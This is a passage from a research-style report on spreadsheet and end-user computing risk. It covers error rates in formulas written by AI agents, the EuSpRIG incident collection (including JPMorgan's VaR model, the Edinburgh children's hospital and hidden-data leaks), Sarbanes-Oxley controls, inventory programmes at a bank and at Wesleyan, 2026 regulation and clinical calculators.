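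Machine-written formulas can also be harder to inspect. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often wrote formulas with many calculations nested inside one another, and people find few of the errors in long formulas. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) examined 900 formulas from one model trained to write them, and found an error rate of 8 percent for formulas with one or two functions and 15.7 percent for those with five or more. Nearly all the formulas ran, so most of the wrong ones gave a plausible result instead of an error message.

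The clearest change is that AI agents sometimes write no formula. Yen and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT, when working inside Excel, tended to calculate results elsewhere and paste in the numbers, which were usually correct. These hard-coded numbers do not update when the inputs change, and an inspector has no formula to check.

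## What happens when an unmanaged spreadsheet fails

Most spreadsheet errors do little harm, but some affect a payment, a contract or a building, and a few make the news. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has collected reports of such failures for about two decades. According to Croll's *An Insight into Spreadsheet User Behaviour* (2011), researchers at two British universities founded the group in 1999 with the UK's customs authority. Thorne and Collins cleaned up its collection and classified 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 by what went wrong.

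### The collection and its twelve categories

Thorne and Collins started with 101 cases that EuSpRIG had catalogued up to early 2024 and added 28 reported since. They removed a duplicate, two cases in which nobody had confirmed that a spreadsheet was involved, and several entries that were not single incidents. They used ChatGPT to propose a first grouping, then corrected it by hand, placing each case in one of twelve categories.

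| Category | What went wrong | 1995–2014 | 2015–19 | 2020–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic | A wrong formula, reference or assumption | 16 | 11 | 8 | 35 |
| Data entry | Somebody typed or copied a wrong value | 10 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Data handling | Pasting, sorting or transferring data corrupted it | 7 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Hidden or embedded data | A shared file contained data that nobody could see | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
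| Governance | Nobody controlled the spreadsheet, or too much relied on it | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Capacity and format | The software cut off or converted data | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Deliberate manipulation | Somebody used a spreadsheet to deceive | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Design | The layout misled its users | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unclassified | The reports do not give a cause | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Disclosure | Somebody sent or published the wrong file | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
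| Broken links | A link between sheets or files failed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Security | Attackers used a spreadsheet to break in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 52 | 27 | 42 | 121 |

Formula, data-entry and data-handling errors account for 71 of the 121 incidents, and they appear in every period. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and recorded a $1.3 billion loss as a gain, and the fund had to cancel a dividend it had promised shareholders. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced that one wrong date had cost it about $92 million.

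About a quarter of the incidents (32) could have happened without any calculation being wrong. They involved hidden data, disclosure, governance, capacity or security, which the usual classifications of spreadsheet errors do not cover. All of these workbooks could pass an audit that checked only for wrong numbers.

The collection cannot show how often spreadsheets fail, because it leaves out errors that people quietly corrected and losses they never traced to a spreadsheet. Its 121 incidents in 31 years are very few compared with the number of spreadsheets in use. This fits the suspicion of Powell and colleagues that devastating errors are rare, but most organisations have no reason to publicise their mistakes. The collection also does not show that failures are becoming more common, with about seven incidents a year from 2010 to 2014 and about six a year since 2020.

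Some of the 121 cases are not separate failures. Three of the six capacity and format cases concern the same problem with gene names, and one of the formula errors is an entry for a broadcast about spreadsheet disasters. The paper's counts also disagree in places. For example, its text mentions three unclassified cases, but its table by period lists five. These problems don't change the broad pattern, but differences of two or three cases between categories mean little.

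### A halved risk estimate at JPMorgan

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against a borrower failing to pay. The traders worked in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much its holdings could lose in a day. The bank expected losses to exceed this estimate on about five trading days in every hundred.

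The U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the events from the bank's emails and interviews with staff. On 16 January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $95 million, which pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million for four days. The bank temporarily raised its limit to $140 million and rushed through a new VaR model that the office had designed, approving it on 30 January. For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, while the old one gave $132 million.

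The new model ran on spreadsheets. Its designer, Patrick Hagan, had never built a VaR model before. He typed data into several workbooks by hand each trading day, often for hours. The bank's model reviewers noted that the process was "error prone" and told the office to automate it, but they approved the model before this was done and nobody followed up.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own inquiry found an error in a formula. According to Thorne and Collins, the formula divided by a sum instead of an average. For example, if a rate moves from 90 to 110, dividing the change of 20 by the average of the two rates (100) gives 20 percent, but dividing it by their sum (200) gives 10 percent. The inquiry concluded that the error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility, which is how much prices move, and so had lowered the VaR.

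Under the old model, the office would have been over its limit continuously from mid-January until May, but under the new one it was never over. By the end of March, the net face value of the portfolio had tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR came from the formula. Staff had predicted a fall of 44 percent before the bank approved the model, although that prediction may have contained the same error. The bank had also built the model partly to get a lower figure. It could have reduced the limit along with the estimate, and somebody recommended $70 million, but the limit stayed at $95 million. Financial Planning Today reported that the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), blamed a high-risk trading strategy, weak management and an inadequate response to warnings. The FCA's announcement lists penalties from three American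 regulators totalling $700 million.

The spreadsheet error helped to disable a warning, but it did not cause the loss by itself. The bank had reviewed the spreadsheet and used it despite knowing its faults. Hagan later called the 50 percent drop "very significant", but at the time nobody questioned a result that solved the office's problem.

### Lost Covid results and renamed genes

Spreadsheet software can also lose or change correct data. A worksheet has a fixed number of rows, so the end of a very long list may be missing once it is loaded. In 2020 about 16,000 Covid test results went missing for a week at Public Health England, then the government's public health agency. Thorne and Collins class this as a capacity or format failure and count it among the cases that affected public health. Rechecking formulas does not reveal such a loss, but comparing the number of records sent and received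 can.

Excel also converts some entries automatically, such as the gene name SEPT1, which it changes to a date in September. In 2016 Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta analysed 35,175 Excel files published alongside research papers and found gene names corrupted in this way throughout the literature. In 2020 the body that names human genes changed some of the names to avoid the conversion, which Thorne and Collins remark proved easier than removing a spreadsheet default from scientific practice. A later study found that the errors were still appearing.

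### Hidden data in shared files

Excel lets people hide rows, columns and whole sheets, but the hidden data stays in the file. A pivot table, which summarises a list, can also keep a copy of the whole list inside the workbook. Anyone who emails or publishes the workbook shares this data too.

The most serious case in the collection began in 2022, when someone sent out a Ministry of Defence spreadsheet with hidden rows that exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied for resettlement in the UK. The leak could have put their lives at risk. For nearly two years, a court order barred anyone from reporting the leak or the order, while the government ran a secret programme to resettle those it judged to be in danger. Reported costs range from hundreds of millions to billions of pounds.

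Other leaks started with routine requests for information. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet. One tab listed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff, which put some of them at serious personal risk. Blackpool Teaching Hospitals had earlier published spreadsheets whose pivot tables still contained the personal data of thousands of staff. The files were online for ten months, and the hospitals had to pay a £185,000 penalty.

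In November 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told public authorities to stop releasing original spreadsheets in reply to freedom of information requests, but leaks continued. South Gloucestershire Council published a workbook with the personal details of 625 people who had commented on a planning application. Royal Cornwall Hospitals released three years of staff sickness records, and Barking and Dagenham Council released about 6,500 lines of data on people in homeless accommodation.

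Hidden data accounted for 2 of the 52 incidents before 2015, 2 of 27 from 2015 to 2019, and 8 of 42 since 2020. Thorne and Collins call this the clearest rise in their collection. They gathered cases in two waves and might have looked harder for leaks in the second, but hidden data accounted for 4 of the 21 incidents since 2020 in each wave.

The recent cases seem more likely to be biased towards organisations whose leaks become public. Six of the eight involve UK public bodies, which have to answer freedom-of-information requests and have a regulator that publishes its penalties. A private company that sent a customer a workbook with hidden rows might never find out, and would have less reason to announce it. More of these leaks are coming to light, but people may not be making the mistake more often.

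### Seven years in the plans of a children's hospital

An error can stay in a spreadsheet for years before anybody acts on it. In 2012 engineers working for NHS Lothian, the health authority for Edinburgh, prepared a spreadsheet of the ventilation needed in every room of a new children's hospital. National guidance recommended ten air changes an hour in critical care rooms, to help control infection, but the spreadsheet listed four. Auditors quoted by The Herald attributed the error to somebody copying the standard figures for four-bed rooms into the critical care entries.

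The auditors' report, NHS Lothian's *Governance and Internal Controls* (2020), lists many missed chances to notice the error. The spreadsheet's cover sheet still referred to ten air changes, which contradicted the cells inside. One bidder for the construction contract submitted a corrected version, but this led nobody to question the winning bidder's version. In 2015 the winning consortium added the word "isolation" to the guidance note on critical care, which made ten air changes seem to apply only to isolation rooms. The note had been correct, but the change made it agree with the wrong cells. Reviewers commented on the spreadsheet many times between 2014 and 2017, but never on critical care.

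In February 2019 NHS Lothian signed a settlement that accepted four air changes, so the mistake became part of the contract. An independent tester then certified the building because it matched the agreed design documents, which included the spreadsheet and its error. Further checks found the problem in June 2019, and in July the Scottish health secretary postponed the opening five days before it was due.

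Thorne and Collins say the error was in the spreadsheet for eight years, but by the auditors' dates it was seven. When the error was discovered, NHS Lothian had already started paying £1.4 million a month for the building, according to BBC News' *Sick Kids opening delayed by unclear NHS design*. The repairs cost about £16 million. CIBSE Journal's *Defective ventilation delayed hospital opening* puts the delay at 20 months. A public inquiry found no evidence that the delay had significantly harmed any patient's treatment.

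The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2025) concluded that the ventilation problems would probably not have arisen without the copying mistake. The auditors described a collective failure and said that no single event was to blame. These views are compatible, because the mistake started the problem and the organisation of the project kept it going. An engineer had decided each room's type without asking clinicians or infection specialists. The project's rules also kept the engineers who wrote the spreadsheet out of the bidding process, so bidders could not ask them whether the figure of four was deliberate. As at JPMorgan, plenty of people knew that the spreadsheet existed, but many of them treated its contents as settled.

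### Knowledge that leaves with staff

In the Edinburgh case the error was in the cells from the beginning, but a spreadsheet can also start to cause errors when the people who use it change. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, a 2,400-metre horse race, was about 37 metres too short. The spreadsheet of starting positions did not record where the course actually began, and experienced staff knew to correct for this. After they left, their successors used the spreadsheet without the correction.

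This could happen without anyone changing a cell, so inspecting the latest edits would not have helped. Thorne and Collins class the case as a data-entry error, but their account fits a governance failure at least as well, because the organisation depended on what a few people remembered. They report no test of whether two people working separately would have sorted the cases the same way, so the counts for the smaller categories depend partly on judgement.

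Thorne and Collins give the Formula One team Williams as an example of an organisation that acted in time. Williams managed the building of its cars with an Excel workbook of 20,000 cells, whose limits had contributed to operational problems, and replaced it with purpose-built systems in 2025. Because these problems had not led to a public disaster, Thorne and Collins discuss Williams separately from the 121 incidents. Other organisations have probably also replaced spreadsheets in time without anyone reporting it.

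### Does harm depend on the error or the decision?

Thorne and Collins argue that the damage depends mainly on how important the spreadsheet is, and less on the type and size of the error. Importance here means which decisions are based on the spreadsheet, who relies on its results and what checks are done first. They compare two organisations that made similar financial mistakes. Conviviality, a British drinks company already in difficulty, made an arithmetic error of £5.2 million in 2018, which contributed to its collapse. Snyder County in Pennsylvania found an error in 2015 and learned that it had about $330,000 more than it expected.

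Two of their other cases are easier to compare. In 2003 a trader at the power company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste mistake that misaligned the company's bids for contracts. The bids were binding, and the mistake cost $24 million. In 2026 a row shifted in an Excel file used to distribute education money in California, and Sutter County received about $105 million instead of $25 million. The county noticed and returned the extra $80 million. The larger error did less lasting damage because the people involved could reverse it. Both spreadsheets moved large sums, which suggests that a spreadsheet's importance alone is not enough to predict harm.

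The argument applies better to wrong numbers than to leaks. The Northern Irish police spreadsheet caused harm because of what it contained and who could read it; nobody used it to make a decision about the officers it named. An organisation that ranked its spreadsheets only by the decisions they support might put a staff list near the bottom. The collection has 15 hidden-data and disclosure cases, so such failures are not rare.

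A more basic problem is that almost every case was collected because something went wrong in public. Thorne and Collins did not score the spreadsheets for importance, and they have no comparison group of important spreadsheets whose errors did no harm. Judging importance afterwards is also partly circular, because a ventilation table looks critical once it has delayed a hospital. Their paired examples make the argument plausible, and it agrees with the finding of Caulkins and colleagues, based on managers' accounts, that errors did less damage where people weighed the figures before acting. A proper test would rate the importance of an organisation's spreadsheets before anyone knew which had errors, then record the harm each error caused.

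## How organisations find and control these tools

An organisation can control a spreadsheet only after someone has found it and worked out what depends on it. In the United States, a law against accounting fraud gave many companies their first strong reason to look for the spreadsheets they relied on.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 requires the senior managers of companies listed on American stock exchanges, including many foreign firms, to assess whether their controls over financial reporting work. These controls are the checks and rules that make a wrong figure in the accounts less likely. An outside auditor then reviews the assessment.

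The Act also affected ordinary spreadsheets. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, explain that the auditing standard for section 404 covered all the IT that a company used to produce its accounts. Managers could not call their controls effective if they found even one "material" deficiency, meaning one that left more than a remote chance of a seriously wrong figure. Accountants usually set the threshold for a serious error at about 5 percent of revenue. An untested workbook that produced the revenue figure could therefore be a material deficiency. The regulator has since replaced this standard, but the managers' duty comes from the Act itself.

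During a webcast in May 2005, Panko asked about 800 finance professionals whether their firm used spreadsheets of material importance in financial reporting, and 88 percent said yes. Only 16 percent said their firm tested nearly all of these spreadsheets, and most respondents counted looking over a spreadsheet as testing. Panko and Ordway expected most firms and auditors to ignore spreadsheets in the first reports or write about them vaguely.

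The one substantial guide they found was a six-page report from 2004 by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). It told companies to list the spreadsheets behind their accounts, rate the risk of each, decide which controls it needed, compare these with the existing controls and plan how to close the gaps. Later programmes have followed much the same order:

| Step | What it starts from | What it produces |
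|---|---|---|
| Search | Managers' knowledge, or the files on a server | A list of possible tools |
| Inventory | The list of possible tools | One entry for each tool, with its purpose |
| Ranking | Facts about each tool's use and complexity | A short list to deal with first |
| Ownership | The ranked inventory | A named person responsible for each tool |
| Testing | The tool and a description of what it should do | Errors to correct and a record of the tests |
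| Change control | The tested version | One approved copy and a history of changes |
| Retirement or replacement | A regular review of the inventory | A closed entry or a new system |

Two case studies describe such programmes from the inside. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a project that began at a mid-sized international bank after its external auditors remarked that the bank's accounts depended heavily on complex spreadsheets. *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) covers a programme at Wesleyan, a British financial services mutual with about 1,500 staff. Wesleyan had not had problems with its spreadsheets, but it wanted to reduce the risk of a large loss.

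### Searching for tools

Both organisations searched mainly by asking managers. The bank sent every manager a template for listing their critical applications. Wesleyan considered scanning its file store, but decided this would be a formidable task, because the store might hold several million files and only a few would need assessment.

Managers do not always know which applications they have. At the bank, Chambers and Hamill had to press them for replies and still were not sure the list was complete. Several highly critical applications were on nobody's list because nobody felt ownership of them. Others had become so routine that staff no longer thought of them as applications.

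In April 2018, Wesleyan sent about 200 managers a short form asking them to rate the process in their department that had the most complex calculations or the greatest effect on the business. Of the replies Turner counted, 108 (81 percent) indicated negligible risk, and the programme took no further action in those departments for the time being. This saved a lot of work, but it relied on the managers' own judgement, and people who build spreadsheets tend to be overconfident about them. A tip-off later led the team to a cluster of spreadsheets that made up for shortcomings in some very old IT systems. The only person who could maintain them was leaving within a month, and Wesleyan quickly found somebody to train as a replacement.

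A server scan does not rely on anyone's memory and can reduce a huge collection to a manageable one. At the food wholesaler in *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, 1,750 workbooks contained macros, but only 84 had more than 500 lines of macro code. The scan also traced links between files and found many that were broken. One summary workbook took data from seven others, but one of them was no longer in the expected place and another no longer had the right sheet. The scan could not show whether anybody still relied on the summary.

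An organisation that searches in two independent ways can also estimate how many tools both searches missed, much as it can with two people inspecting a spreadsheet. Suppose managers declare 120 critical tools. Somebody else starts from the monthly accounts and the main payments, traces the figures back to their sources, and finds 40 critical tools, 30 of which are on the managers' list. The managers declared three-quarters of the tools found by tracing. If they declared the same share of all critical tools, the organisation has about 160. The true number is higher if both searches tend to miss the same ones. Neither Chambers and Hamill nor Turner reports such a comparison.

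### Ranking them by criticality

Criticality is how much harm would follow if a tool gave a wrong result or stopped working. At the bank, a tool belonged in the inventory if it met any one of six conditions:

- Staff used it for financial or regulatory reporting.
- It could change the financial statements by a material amount.
- Staff used it to decide on significant investments or spending.
- It ran a core business function.
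- It supported decisions about earning revenue.
- Staff sent it outside the bank.

The last condition is useful because it covers files that could leak hidden data, even if no important decision depends on them. Some managers still declared too many tools and others too few, and many needed help applying the conditions.

PwC suggested rating spreadsheets by their complexity and use. Chambers and Hamill thought this unsuitable for a bank that commonly made transactions of more than a billion euros, because even a simple spreadsheet could cause a large loss there.

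Staff at Wesleyan scored each tool from 1 to 3 for complexity and for materiality. A complexity score of 1 meant a plain list without formulas, and 3 meant complex formulas, macros or links to other sources. A materiality score of 3 meant that the tool supported financial or regulatory reporting or held private information. Staff then answered yes-or-no questions about backups, testing, access, documentation and whether a second person could repair the tool. A spreadsheet used these answers to calculate a colour. Blue required no action and green required awareness of the tool. Amber required a plan, which the team expected the department to carry out within three months. Red required a repair within a month, or before the next use if that was later.

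If a tool's two scores added up to 5 or more, staff had to follow a formal development process. A plain list scored 1 for complexity, so its total could not exceed 4, however much depended on it. Wrong entries in a ventilation spreadsheet delayed the opening of the Edinburgh children's hospital, and that kind of file could score low on this scale. While preparing to report to the executives, the team also limited the red rating to tools whose failure could cause lost business, a financial loss or a breach of the law. A tool whose failure could at worst lead to poor outcomes for customers could no longer be rated red.

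Panko and Ordway criticise the stress on complexity for another reason. They argue that the number of errors depends mainly on a spreadsheet's length, because people get about 2 percent of formulas wrong, and difficult programs have only about four times as many errors per line as simple ones. At these rates, a simple workbook with 1,000 formulas would contain about 20 errors, and a difficult one with 50 formulas about four. This is a good reason to inspect long workbooks, but it doesn't show which errors would matter. The bank's conditions are probably a better starting point, and length can then help decide how much testing each critical tool needs.

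### Owners, tests and changes

The bank's policy made business managers responsible for the tools in their departments. The operational risk department owned the policy, the IT department owned the standards for controls, and internal audit enforced both. In practice, few managers felt responsible. They agreed that uncontrolled spreadsheets were a risk in general, but believed that their own were well controlled or unimportant.

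The standards covered testing, documentation, backups, access, changes and versions. Chambers and Hamill say that nothing in them would have surprised a software developer, but the managers lacked the skills to apply them and the project team underestimated how much help the managers would need.

Some tools were impossible to test as they stood. One spreadsheet compared the trades in the bank's trading system with those in its general ledger. Staff loaded a report from each system, ran a 400-line macro, and then edited the result heavily by hand to correct shortcomings in the original reports. Because so much of the work was manual, the only way to test it would have been to reproduce the whole report independently. Controlling it meant rebuilding it so that somebody could check each stage.

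In Wesleyan's pilot, which covered 20 spreadsheets from each of two finance departments, a surprising proportion were rated red. This was mainly because someone could accidentally change a formula or the data, although Turner found no evidence that this had happened. Staff could save an approved copy that nobody could edit, then use a free Excel feature to compare the working version with it before the next use. This moved several spreadsheets from red to amber. Most of these stayed amber because nobody could show that they had been tested. The comparison reveals changes made since the copy was approved, but not errors already in it.

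The finance staff replied that auditors and other professionals would challenge any suspicious results. Such challenges only test whether the results look reasonable, so they miss many errors that look plausible.

Wesleyan's actuaries, who estimate what the firm will owe its policyholders, already had a stronger system. Every workbook they used for valuations had three extra sheets. One recorded who had done the work and who had checked it, another described the changes and the checks, and the third explained the workbook's purpose and how to use it. A macro verified that staff had filled these in, but could not assess the quality of the checks.

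Testing and change control also do little against a person who supplies false data. Panko and Ordway describe John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, who hid losses that reached $691 million. Back-office staff were supposed to calculate the value at risk of his trades from independent data, but he persuaded them to use figures from his own computer, which he altered. This could have worked even if every formula was correct. The control that failed was separation of duties, under which the person whose work is being measured does not supply the measurements.

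### Retiring and replacing tools

An inventory goes out of date as soon as people change jobs or build something new. Each month, Wesleyan sends managers a list of their tools that are due for an annual review and asks whether each one is still in use and suitable. The first replies, in 2019, showed that some tools were no longer in use and others had new owners.

Replacing a tool takes longer. In 2019, Wesleyan was working to replace an unsupported database from 2003 that held a substantial amount of business, a set of spreadsheets for staff absences and disciplinary cases, and the tools around an ageing finance system. Turner does not report any of these replacements as finished.

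At the bank, the queue for IT development was so long that most tools could not move to official systems in the short term. The search for tools also revealed that some staff had put considerable effort into producing reports that the official systems could already produce.

### What the two programmes found and what staff resisted

Chambers and Hamill had created the bank's first inventory of these tools and improved several important finance spreadsheets when a change of executives ended support for the project and the bank suspended it. The bank had never decided who should coordinate the work, and neither of the obvious candidates, the operational risk and IT departments, wanted to do it. Chambers and Hamill concluded that it was hard to find the tools and reduce their risks, but harder to get the organisation to agree on how to manage them.

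Wesleyan's inventory listed 158 applications in November 2018. Eight were red, 14 amber, 116 green and 20 blue. Seven departments held 85 percent of them, so a programme with little money could start with a few departments.

The figure of 158 undercounts the tools at Wesleyan. The accounting operations department had submitted only eight by then, which Turner calls the tip of the iceberg because the department used thousands of spreadsheets to process transactions. The department then agreed to submit one of each kind, and by May 2019 it had assessed 60. Counting kinds of spreadsheet is sensible for risk management, because one faulty template can affect every copy, but it makes the total hard to compare with a count of files.

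Staff at the bank resisted certification more than training. Three sessions on good practice in Excel drew more than 70 people. All of them used Excel regularly, but only five had ever taken a course in it, and none knew about its feature for auditing formulas. But the steering committee was uncomfortable when the project proposed requiring people who ran critical spreadsheets to pass an exam. Its members agreed that bus drivers need a higher standard of licence than car drivers, but did not want to apply that principle to spreadsheets. The project could only offer a voluntary course, which seven people took.

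At Wesleyan, resistance was greatest when a poor rating meant an entry in the company's risk register, because internal audit and eventually the executives would see it. The team encouraged departments to improve their controls first to avoid an entry. This gave departments a reason to fix their spreadsheets, but also to answer the questions generously. The actuaries objected to extra work on top of their own system, but one manager was keen to cooperate because the policy helped justify replacing a system that the department had wanted to change.

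Between March and May 2019, the ratings of some of Wesleyan's tools changed from red to amber or green. These ratings show whether staff reported having controls. Neither organisation inspected a sample of spreadsheets before and after its programme, so nobody knows whether the number of errors fell.

### Four outcomes after discovery

*Leaving the Shadow* covers 27 shadow systems from 17 organisations in Germany and Switzerland. For each system, Fürstenau and colleagues recorded what the organisation did after discovering it, whether it was widely used, whether its task was important, how strict the IT rules were, and whether the business unit and IT department trusted each other.

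They also recorded technical and social deficiencies. Technical deficiencies were outdated technology or poor links to other systems. Social ones could be dependence on a few people, an unreliable supplier or a tool that no longer suited the task.

| Outcome | Systems | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out: the organisation stopped using it and put nothing in its place | 4 | Both deficiencies, few users, an unimportant task, lenient rules, little trust |
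| Replacement by another system | 11 | Both deficiencies, few users, an important task |
| IT-managed: the IT department took it over | 4 | No deficiencies, many users, an important task, strict rules, little trust |
| Business-managed: the business unit kept it openly | 8 | No deficiencies, an important task, lenient rules, little trust |

A recycling firm phased out a system that used satellite positioning to route its trucks. The technology had aged quickly and the software supplier had gone bankrupt. The IT department decided the task could wait for a larger project. At a mid-sized bank, the IT department took over a system that worked well and delivered market data to several departments, under a policy of centralising such systems.

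Quality separated the systems that survived from those that did not. Organisations phased out or replaced 15 systems, 14 of which had both kinds of deficiency. Of the 12 that survived, ten had neither and two had only technical deficiencies. Among the survivors, strict rules distinguished the systems that moved to the IT department from those that stayed with the business unit. Wide use also helped systems survive, and six of the eight largest remained in use.

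Such a clean division calls for some caution. The researchers usually relied on one person's account of each system, given after the outcome, and people may remember a system as worse once the organisation has scrapped it. They could also study only systems that people were willing to discuss. Their six patterns, which divide replacement and business-managed systems into two versions each, cover 22 of the 27 cases, and some patterns are based on only two or three cases.

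Trust mattered most when an organisation replaced a system. In four of the replacements, the business unit and the IT department trusted each other. At an IT services firm, for instance, the employee who had built a project-planning database helped to design its successor, so the firm kept that person's knowledge. In five others there was little trust, and Fürstenau and colleagues compare the result to a hostile takeover.

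### What financial regulators expect in 2026

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software that does not use such theory. The exclusion depends on the type of calculation, so moving a model into Excel does not exempt it. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran on spreadsheets but applied statistical theory, so it would count as a model.

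Each bank should use its own risk management to decide what controls to apply to tools outside the definition. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of both.

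The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets binding rules for how financial firms manage IT risk. Under Article 16, firms must test and approve every system before they use it and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical systems. These duties also apply to systems that users develop or manage outside the IT function, though firms can adapt the duties to the level of risk.

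The British rules fall between the two. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It lists end-user computing among the methods firms use in daily operations, and the regulator considers it good practice to test any such method that supports business decisions. The regulator expects sound and clearly documented controls even for simple calculations that are not models.

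Suppose a clerk builds a workbook that totals the cash at all of a bank's branches every morning. In the United States, the guidance leaves controls on the workbook to the bank. In the EU, the bank must test and approve it in proportion to its importance. In Britain, a bank covered by the principles should have documented controls for it.

### Prohibition or support

The case for prohibition is strongest when using the tool at all is dangerous. If staff paste customers' details into a public chatbot, checking the chatbot's answer afterwards does not undo the disclosure. A ban is also easy to state and can cover every employee at once, whereas an assessment like Wesleyan's takes time for each tool. Fürstenau and colleagues cite earlier research in which strict IT rules discouraged unauthorised systems.

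The case for permitting and supporting end-user tools is that staff need them to fill gaps in the official systems, so Chambers and Hamill saw no point in trying to eliminate them. Heavy spreadsheet users at the bank felt somewhat guilty but thought they had no alternative. A ban would have left the gaps and given staff more reason to hide their tools. Staff cooperated most when the project offered to make their work faster as well as safer.

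Chambers and Hamill also proposed a compromise in which everybody would keep ordinary Excel, but staff would have to ask their manager for advanced tools, such as the macro editor and the Access database program. Managers would then know who was building complex applications. The IT department did not want to administer the requests, so the bank never tried the scheme.

There is only weak evidence that banning tools or providing official ones reduces hidden use. The University of Melbourne's survey could not show whether bans on generative AI work, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study found private use at many companies that had bought official subscriptions. Some British public authorities kept releasing original spreadsheets after the data protection regulator told them to stop.

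There is equally little evidence on errors. In experiments, inspection by several people finds errors, but an organisation can require inspection only for tools it knows about. A policy of supporting these tools therefore has an advantage, because people have more reason to report a tool if they expect help with it than if they expect to lose it. But that is an inference from how staff behaved in a few organisations, and nobody has compared error rates under the two policies. An organisation could make the comparison by introducing its policy in one group of departments at a time, and by searching for tools and inspecting a sample in every department before and after.

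An employer that provides an approved chatbot can choose the terms on which the supplier handles company data, and its staff have less need for private accounts. But the employer still has to find the scripts that employees write with the chatbot and add them to its inventory.

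## Spreadsheets and calculators in patient care

Hospital staff build and borrow small tools for much the same reasons as staff in banks and insurance companies. They use some spreadsheets to plan admissions or holiday rotas, but others to calculate how much of a drug to give a child.

### What clinical decision tools do

Clinical decision tools, such as dose calculators and risk charts, can be on paper or in software. In *Decision tools in health care*, Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006) wanted a single name for both because they do the same job for a doctor. Under their definition, a tool must contain some medical knowledge, help a health professional or patient make a decision, concern a real patient, and be used before the decision is made.

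A printed chart for reading off a patient's risk of heart disease meets all four criteria. A blood test does not, because it provides a measurement without explaining what it means, but a sheet that explains how to interpret the result does. A computer simulator for training doctors counts as a decision tool only when the doctor enters the details of a patient they are treating. The same file can therefore be a teaching aid for one person and a decision tool for another, whatever its author intended.

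Many of these tools only do short sums, but they can still prevent serious mistakes. A child's dose of phenytoin, a drug for prolonged seizures, depends on weight. At 18 mg per kilogram, a child of 13 kg needs 234 mg. *What is the easier and more reliable dose calculation for iv Phenytoin* (2013) reports that, at this rate, 9.3 percent of answers worked out without a calculator were wrong by more than a tenth, compared with 0.66 percent of those worked out with one. Using a rounder number, 20 mg per kilogram, worked as well as supplying a calculator. At that rate, people without a calculator made such errors only 0.33 percent of the time, and took a median of 4 seconds instead of 18.

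Hand calculations in radiotherapy can contain errors too. *FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look‐up tables* (2020) describes a clinic that tested a new automatic dose form against its old hand calculations and found that several of them contained errors its second checks had missed. None of the errors had made a significant difference to the total dose.

A faulty tool therefore has to be compared with what people would do without it. The main difference is that a doctor's slip in mental arithmetic makes one patient's dose wrong, whereas a wrong formula can affect every patient whose details it processes. *Code Wisely* (Cardan, Covington and Popple, 2021) raises this danger about software that hospitals write for themselves.

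### How clinicians come to use their own tools

Hospitals usually keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions in an official system, the electronic health record. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, studied the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital that had introduced its system more than two years earlier. They interviewed 17 people, observed six users at work, and found eleven workarounds that had become permanent.

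One workaround was to keep separate files in Word and Excel. A physician complained that colleagues added three to five notes a day for each patient and that each note had to be opened and closed separately, so the physician kept a summary in Word. The staff who planned admissions kept the whole schedule in Excel because the record system could not plan months ahead. Others wrote their letters in Word because they thought the system's letters were ugly. The staff recognised that they had to type things twice and sometimes forgot to update the official record.

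Some IT staff knew about this sort of file. Four of the seven people who told the researchers about it were on the record system's support team.

For *The Paradoxes of Digital Tools in Hospitals* (2024), Wosny, Strasser and Hastings interviewed 52 doctors and nurses from 14 hospitals in Switzerland. Twelve of them (23 percent) said they used unauthorised tools, such as private devices and messaging apps, often discreetly. Twenty-two had found workarounds, and eight reported customised IT solutions that staff had developed. Twenty said they had to adapt to the tools they were given and could not reject them. The researchers recruited participants through social media, newsletters and acquaintances, so these shares do not apply to Swiss hospital staff in general.

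Both studies show that clinicians, like office workers, fill gaps in official systems with whatever is on the computer. It is an inference that some of them fill gaps in dosing software the same way, because neither study describes anyone building a dose calculator. The evidence for home-made calculation tools comes mostly from hospital physicists, who plan and check radiation treatments. Salomons and Kelly (2015), in *A survey of Canadian medical physicists*, explain that commercial suppliers write software for the most common needs and take time to catch up with new techniques, so physicists write programs for the rest.

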